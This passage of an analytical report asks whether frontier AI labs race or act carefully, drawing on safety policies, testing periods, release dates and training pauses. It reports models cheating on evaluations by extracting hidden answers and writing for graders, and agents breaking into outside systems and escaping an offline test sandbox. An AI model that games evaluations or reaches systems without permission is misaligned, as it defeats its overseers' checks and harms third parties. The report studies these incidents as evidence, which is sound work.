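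In July 2026, Anthropic also revised the threshold itself. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level. The threshold is meant to capture the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build more capable AI models with people doing less and less of the work. Changing a limit while approaching it is the kind of drift that Vaughan found at NASA, but Anthropic declared the revised threshold met only four months later, which a company looking for an excuse would have avoided. The declaration is also more credible because Anthropic made it in a prospectus, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits.

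The outside check was useful but incomplete. Anthropic had reported in August that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR saw the private version of the report and, according to Zinner, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. If experts with private data can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold is a poor basis for an automatic pause.

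METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose the redactions. Anthropic's concern may well be valid, and it means that competition can limit outside checking even at a lab that invites it.

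A company can choose to pause even if its policy doesn't require it. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

### Competitor clauses at other labs

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. It could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower.

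The April 2025 revision kept two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. This isn't obviously weaker than the 2023 rule, which also took safeguards into account. But "sufficiently" leaves more to judgement than a fixed rating does, and OpenAI's leaders have the final say.

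The revision also added a clause allowing OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI argued, much as Anthropic did, that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk for everyone and limits how much one company's safeguards can achieve.

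These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which set no minimum. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose most labs block 95% of dangerous requests and one careless lab blocks 40%. A lab using such a clause could drop to 45% and still be more protective than the careless one, limited only by its own judgement about overall risk.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some protections as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

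By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. According to the institute, these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to go first, or defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide, so the proposals, even if sincere, don't yet bind anyone.

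### Whether good practice spreads

Anthropic's founders hoped that competition could also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his account, a lab adopts a responsible practice, and some people join the lab because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice after hearing from a few of them. Customers and journalists can create similar pressure. Rivals can also copy safety techniques directly from published research.

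Amodei acknowledges a problem with this strategy. A lab has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy despite many mistakes, but he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The recruiting story is also his own observation of a process that outsiders can't easily see.

The spread of safety frameworks is a better test of Amodei's argument. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Some companies also copied its filters for questions about biological weapons. METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025. This is what we would expect if Amodei's argument is right, and Anthropic's example very likely made some difference.

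Governments and outside researchers also did much to spread safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea and helped Anthropic with the first one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. A company that published one afterwards may have been copying Anthropic, keeping its word to governments or preparing for regulation. Some places now require frameworks by law, so publishing one is even weaker evidence that a company is being careful.

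In the twelve policies covered by *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the elements that might force a company to stop are less common than those that let it continue. All twelve policies have deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Naver and NVIDIA have a halting condition but no capability threshold to trigger it.

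Amodei's own mechanism can explain this pattern. Recruits and customers can see that a company has a framework or a team of testers, and a rival can match these at modest cost. They can't easily see whether a rival would keep a promise to stop, and a rival that kept one could lose its place in the race. So imitation should work best for visible, affordable precautions. Those precautions still matter, and Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better safeguards than it otherwise would have.

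Companies can also copy one another's exceptions. Anthropic introduced its competitor clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar wording by the following April. By mid-2026, four leading labs had weakened their pledges to pause. They may have followed one another, or all four may have responded to the same politics and found their thresholds hard to apply. Either way, the race to the top produced more frameworks but did not preserve their strongest promise, the pledge to pause.

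Anthropic now relies more on public goals that it doesn't treat as binding. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a goal can motivate a company without binding it. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded its own work, and the goal didn't require it to delay a model.

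### What the scorecards measure

Most people don't have time to compare twelve policies, so several groups score the companies. The best known of these scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's index. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey, up to 3 June. Seven reviewers graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

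| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D | No |
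| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. It was the weakest area, and six of the nine companies failed it. Every company scored better on sharing information than on existential safety.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share this concern. A panel that thought such risks remote would probably have given higher grades for existential safety. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C was a consensus or an average of an A and an F. These objections apply less to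 the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can check it for Anthropic by reading successive versions of the policy.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral lets customers download its models and add their own controls, and argues that independent scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is partly right. One of the index's indicators covers protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, or further training, and a company that gives away its model can't stop customers from trying to remove those safeguards. But their removal may be a real danger. Anthropic warned in 2023 that models released this way might be unable to pass Anthropic's own tests for misuse. Openness also doesn't explain all of Mistral's result, because a company with open models can still publish a full safety framework, and the institute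 found that Mistral had not.

A more general weakness is that disclosure is easier to score than conduct. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may earn a better grade. Z.ai, the lowest of the five, beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 points, so a little credit for disclosure could have decided their order.

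In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 AI companies on eight promises they had made to the US government. Seven of the companies made the promises in July 2023, and the others did so later. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them, using only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

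The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies got zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Some of the eleven also do little model development, so the promise hardly applied to them. Apple signed in July 2024 and had five months to produce evidence, while the first signatories had seventeen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof. Their scores are best read as a measure of how much the public could verify, which was about half on average.

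METR's comparison records which elements each policy contains instead of grading it. That makes it easier to reproduce than a panel's opinion, but it doesn't measure strength, so a company can add a condition to a promise and still be recorded as having made one. Six of the twelve policies had all nine of the elements METR listed: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The first four are the companies that, according to the Future of Life Institute, have weakened their pledges to pause.

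The index's overall grades can fail to reflect the same change. Anthropic had a C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025, and kept it after the February rewrite. The reviewers criticised the rewrite, and the institute recommended reversing it. But pause commitments are a small part of the 37 indicators, and better testing or disclosure can offset a weaker promise in the overall grade. The weaker promise matters more than those improvements to an observer who wants to know what sets a lab's pace.

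None of these rankings is designed to show whether the industry as a whole is being careful or racing. Even in a race, one company would be the most careful and would rank first. Rising grades wouldn't show that the race had slowed either, since labs could publish better reports while racing harder.

The retreat from pause pledges is more informative. Suppose a lab would weaken its pledge with probability 0.2 on the careful path, perhaps because its tests had proved unreliable, and with probability 0.7 on the competitive path. One retreat then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.29, and an observer who started at even odds should put 22% on the careful path. Four such retreats would lower that to below 1% if the labs had decided independently. They probably didn't, because they watch one another and face the same governments, so the right figure is likely much closer to 22%. An observer who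 accepts Anthropic's explanation that its thresholds were unworkable could put it higher still, since a careful lab would then have been more likely to rewrite its policy too.

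## Testing time, release dates and spending

A lab can keep its safety framework unchanged and still give testers less time to apply it. Testing periods, release dates and budgets show what a lab did, so they are harder to fake than a policy, although the lab still chooses how much of this information to publish.

### How long testers get

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at the company or tested its models from outside. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and discovered some worrying capabilities only after two months. They reportedly had less than a week with o3, which was about to be released. The article linked the rush to competition, particularly from the Chinese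 company DeepSeek. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless".

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson answered the question about time by pointing to a policy, the newly revised Preparedness Framework.

System cards and evaluators' own reports allow a partial check. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model and spot checks to collect the testing periods stated in these documents. The table gives the main ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio is a biosecurity group.

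| Model | Release | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI began recruiting experts about seven months ahead |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About ten weeks, inferred from the dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR, 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR, about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR, 15 days or three weeks, depending on the document |
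| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR, three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, a week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR, two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI, 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI, 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days |

These figures support the claim that testing time fell sharply after GPT-4, but the fall had happened by September 2024, and OpenAI's testing periods have not steadily declined since. METR had more time to test o3 than the newspaper's sources described, perhaps because testers got access at different times. It also had more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. Anthropic's testing periods were short throughout. The list covers only models whose testing periods are public, so it may not represent the industry.

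The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most kinds of test. METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, which might just meet that standard. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20 days.

In July 2026, some testers still complained of getting "just days instead of weeks" for testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap stops them from running large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". If he is right, testers have a reason to keep quiet, and public complaints probably understate the problem.

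### When a short test is enough

GPT-4's testers had to work out what to look for. Later testers can rerun existing tests, often with AI agents doing much of the work, so they might cover more in eight days in 2026 than testers did in a month in 2023. A small update also needs less testing than a new model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that basic access may be enough for a minor update, but they want deeper access when capabilities jump. Extra time matters most when evaluators have to design new tests, fix faulty ones or run them again.

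Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have needed that kind of work. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received a version of it on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule. Apollo's judgment that it could not finish the job is better evidence of too little time than the number of days.

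More testing time would not have fixed every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

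Whether anyone tested the version that the public received is a more useful measure than the number of days spent testing. METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only to an earlier version of GPT-4.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Anthropic ran its own final tests on the released version. An early version can be safer or more dangerous than the final one, so even a long test of it can't fully show how dangerous the released version is.

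Whether a test result ever changed a release is even better evidence. Suppose a careful lab's tests would justify delaying or altering one release in five. The probability that it makes twelve releases without changing any is $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%, whereas a lab that ignores its tests would be certain to do so. Twelve unchanged releases in a row would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.07 for a careful lab over one that ignores its tests, which is far stronger evidence than a short testing period. However, labs may fix problems quietly, so an observer needs them to report the changes as well as the scores.

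Even a perfect test just before release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The incident supports this argument, though Apollo stood to gain from making it because it was working to become an embedded evaluator.

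### Late and missing system cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing, although Google had promised the US government and an international summit that it would publish such reports. Google then published a six-page card, called the suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate", and said that a fuller report would follow when the final version of the model became generally available. Fortune also reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had called the card's safety information "meager" on X. Google was treating the first version as unfinished, although people were already using it.

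That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted this with Musk's long record of warning about AI.

OpenAI's recent record is fuller. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September and lists outside tests by UK AISI and Apollo. OpenAI also documented smaller releases, including GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. According to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, GPT-5.6 went live on 9 July, so outsiders had almost two weeks before the release to read METR's warning about its own measurements.

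As with safety statements, a missing model card is more informative than one published on time, because a lab that had done the tests could easily describe them. A late card is somewhere in between, since the lab may have released the model before finishing its tests or only before finishing the document. The dates of the tests would show which.

### Releases that follow a rival's

Journalists often treat a release soon after a rival's as a sign of a race. Some will happen by chance. Suppose a company's rivals make 20 releases a year on random days. Each has a probability of $1-7/365$ of missing a given seven-day period, so the probability that at least one falls in the week up to the company's own release is

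$$1-\left(1-\frac{7}{365}\right)^{20}\approx 0.32$$

About 32% of the company's releases would therefore look like responses even if it ignored its rivals completely.

The table lists twelve releases in the year to 17 November 2026. The dates up to March 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and from miclchen. The date for Claude Opus 5 comes from Willison, and the date for GPT-5.6 comes from Callahan. The dates for the GPT-6 models are those of OpenAI's safety documents, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

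| Date | Model | Company | Days since a rival's last release on this list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | – |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 6 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 17 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 0 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 28 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 154 |
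| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 15 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 41 |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna update | OpenAI | 75 |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 94 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 116 |

Three of the twelve releases, or 25%, came within a week of a rival's release if both models from 5 February count. That is below 32%, but the comparison is unfair because the list is incomplete and includes far fewer than 20 rival releases for any company. With the numbers on the list, the same formula predicts about 1.3 close releases. Chance alone would produce three or more roughly one time in eight, so the list is not convincing evidence that releases cluster. Starting the list a week later would remove one of the three.

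The testing dates weaken the case further. UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November, five days before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Anthropic was already preparing the release by then, so Google's launch could have changed the release date but not the decision to build the model. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo had in January.

A convincing cluster of release dates could have causes other than racing. Companies may all avoid holidays or get new chips at the same time, and a company can hold back a fully tested model until a rival's launch to get publicity. Labs could also be racing without a cluster, since one can rush to release before its rival. Tests cut short after a competitor's announcement would be stronger evidence of racing.

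The test is also weak. If a racing company released a model within a week after a rival did half the time, instead of the 32% expected by chance, an observer would need roughly 45 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At OpenAI's release rate on this list, that would take more than five years.

### Money, people and chips

In Gan's model, a careful industry would cut the share of computing power it gives to capability research. Labs rarely publish that share or the share they give to safety. OpenAI came closest in July 2023, when it promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was set up to work on how to control AI smarter than people, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024.

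OpenAI promised safety work 20% of the chips it had at the time, spread over four years. If its supply grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total. A useful disclosure would give safety's share of all computing power used each year. It would also need to define safety work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Counts of safety staff depend on the same definition, and a researcher without chips may not be able to do much.

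Capital spending is easier to find but harder to interpret. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres that both serve customers and train new models. A careful developer would also need chips, including for safety research, so its safety budget would be a tiny fraction of capital spending on either path. Heavy spending is better evidence of pressure to move quickly, because a company that has to pay for its data centres loses more by waiting.

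Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying secret software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Willison puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026 at $65 billion, or about $124,000 a minute. Anthropic could therefore buy one of these vulnerabilities with less than a minute's revenue, while a small evaluator may not be able to afford several. A lack of money at the leading labs does not explain why outside testing is so limited. But if labs paid for more of it, evaluators would have another reason to avoid displeasing them.

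### The pace of progress

Release dates show when the public gets a model, which can be long after a lab has trained it. OpenAI provided a more direct measure on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of *pretraining* loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

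$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th correct token (a word or part of a word). Raschka (2026) explains this in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 25%, that token adds 1.39 to the sum, compared with 0.69 at 50%.

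OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on part of its own code. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. By these lines, loss fell further in the nine months to November than in the preceding three years.

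The commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, suggesting that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. If so, the earlier line was unusually flat and the later one partly reflects catching up. Averaged over the whole period, the fitted lines give a fall of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about double the old rate. Only results from the next few models can show whether the faster rate will last. Raschka would like to see the results plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of heavier spending.

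There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had little unseen text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

Loss also misses everything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Conversely, loss shows a break in 2026 that capability indexes do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning (summarised in Techkoll, *METR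 föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Faster progress does not by itself mean OpenAI is on the competitive path, because safety work could have sped up too. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol during the acceleration, when METR's main test could no longer measure the model reliably. A developer that timed its releases according to safety would have had reason to wait for a better test. METR judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, which makes the release easier to defend, but this reassurance depended partly on how capable the rival models were.

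Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki also proposed that labs adopt common limits on loss and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. On 4 December, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind". Anthropic had followed OpenAI's disclosure within two weeks, as Amodei's race to the top predicts. But publishing did not slow either lab down, and a lab could keep racing even under the limits Pachocki proposed. Lorica reports that Anthropic warned that labs under such a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the wait to find better training methods.

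## Cases in which a company delayed or paused its own work

A lab that holds back a model gives its rivals time, which a racing lab should be especially unwilling to do. Voluntary delays therefore look like some of the best evidence for the careful path. Most of the prominent cases date from 2026 and come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the table, "incident" means that a model acted on real computer systems without permission.

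| Case | What the company held back | How long | Stated reason | Did an incident force it? | Who could check the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Release of the full GPT-2 | Nine months | Misuse, such as fake news | No | The public |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Training of Mythos Preview, by undoing recent work | Three days of training | The model was learning to cheat | No | Staff |
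| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to its training tasks | About a month | Too many faulty tasks | No | Staff |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of Mythos Preview | Four months, by Amodei's count | Misuse, mainly for hacking | No | The public, except for the starting date |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Security and alignment | Yes | Staff |
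| Anthropic, August 2026 | Riskier training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Containment and monitoring | Yes | Staff |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A gap in network controls | Yes | Staff |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standards of security and alignment | No, according to Amodei | Staff, and embedded evaluators if their access extends that far |

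### Holding back a finished model

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published their own copy, so the delay kept a model of that size from the public for only about six months. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it lost little revenue by waiting.

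Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's later statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Marcus counted two months, perhaps from a later starting date, since Anthropic was already training the model in February. Outsiders can see that a model is not on sale but not when it was ready, so they can't tell how much revenue the company gave up.

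A company that delays a release can keep using the model internally, including to help build the next one. The delay may protect the public from misuse while hardly slowing development. Pauses in training and internal use are better evidence about a lab's pace, but much harder to verify.

### Pausing after something goes wrong

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July after discovering that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. It told the public on 18 August. The company kept its largest reinforcement-learning run paused for longer while it looked for more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that the model would act as its developers intended.

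Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the attack, a small sum for a company of its size. OpenAI also said its new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some parts of training. This expense matters more because it is ongoing, making it an installment cost in CSET's terms. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It may have planned some of them earlier, but it stopped training within two weeks of discovering the attack.

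Then, on 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet during a test that was supposed to keep it offline. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped both training its most advanced models and running its most capable ones. OpenAI gave up more than it would have by pausing training alone, because staff couldn't use those models for research either. The company said it would restart once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break the system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told the AP it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

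Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If the 1 October date is right, the public went three weeks without knowing that the pause had ended.

Both pauses are also hard to see in OpenAI's release dates. Gizmodo reports that the first covered the unreleased model Astra, yet OpenAI dated GPT-6 Astra's system card 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 7 October, six days after the reported restart. Those models may have been nearly finished already, in which case the pauses could still delay later ones.

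Anthropic's summer pause was even harder to see. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that, after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, the company had paused riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic said it had made the changes over the past month, so the pause was probably under way when it gave Axios that assurance.

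Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. The pause made another incident less likely but also interrupted an outside check. By the end of August, the company had restarted those tests and most of the reinforcement learning, but it kept some high-risk training tasks on hold until people could review them.

A racing lab has many reasons to pause after a public break-in, since it could lose customers, attract regulators or suffer the next attack itself. If a careful lab pauses after such an incident with probability 0.95 and a racing one with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which should raise an observer's probability of the careful path from 50% to 54%. How a lab decides when to restart is more informative. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the summer pauses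 a good first step but said he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Two holds that came before the incidents

In February, Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to write for its grader. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive disclaimers, which earned a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the tasks.

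By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. So in April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for roughly a month while engineers rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and put them back only after fixing them. Training itself may have continued, because Anthropic describes freezing changes to the tasks rather than stopping the runs that used them.

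Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

These decisions came months before the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, and the public didn't hear about the training problems until August. A company that wanted only public praise would have had little reason to make these decisions. However, a model that cheats is also a worse product, so a lab that was racing might have discarded the same three days of work. Anthropic described the episodes in a post defending its record after the incidents, and it had a strong incentive to choose examples that made it look careful.

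### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to reveal a training pause over the incidents. By then, every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios. The other labs may have paused without announcing it, as Anthropic did at first.

Google declined to release its finished image generator, Imagen, in 2022, and Meta did the same with its speech generator, Voicebox, in 2023. Both companies cited possible misuse. Neither decision meant that the company stopped training models.

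Some delays come from technical problems rather than safety concerns. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Earlier that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had put off its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Both companies could still have been racing as fast as possible. A lab with this kind of problem might be tempted to call the delay a safety measure.

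### What the company heads said in September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that AI development should slow down, Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. More than 1,100 employees of leading labs had already signed a petition asking the US government to help create a way to slow development.

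The leaders promised much less than they endorsed:

- Amodei set out three steps, as Amodei recalls in his second essay. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did, and it has since begun working with evaluators.
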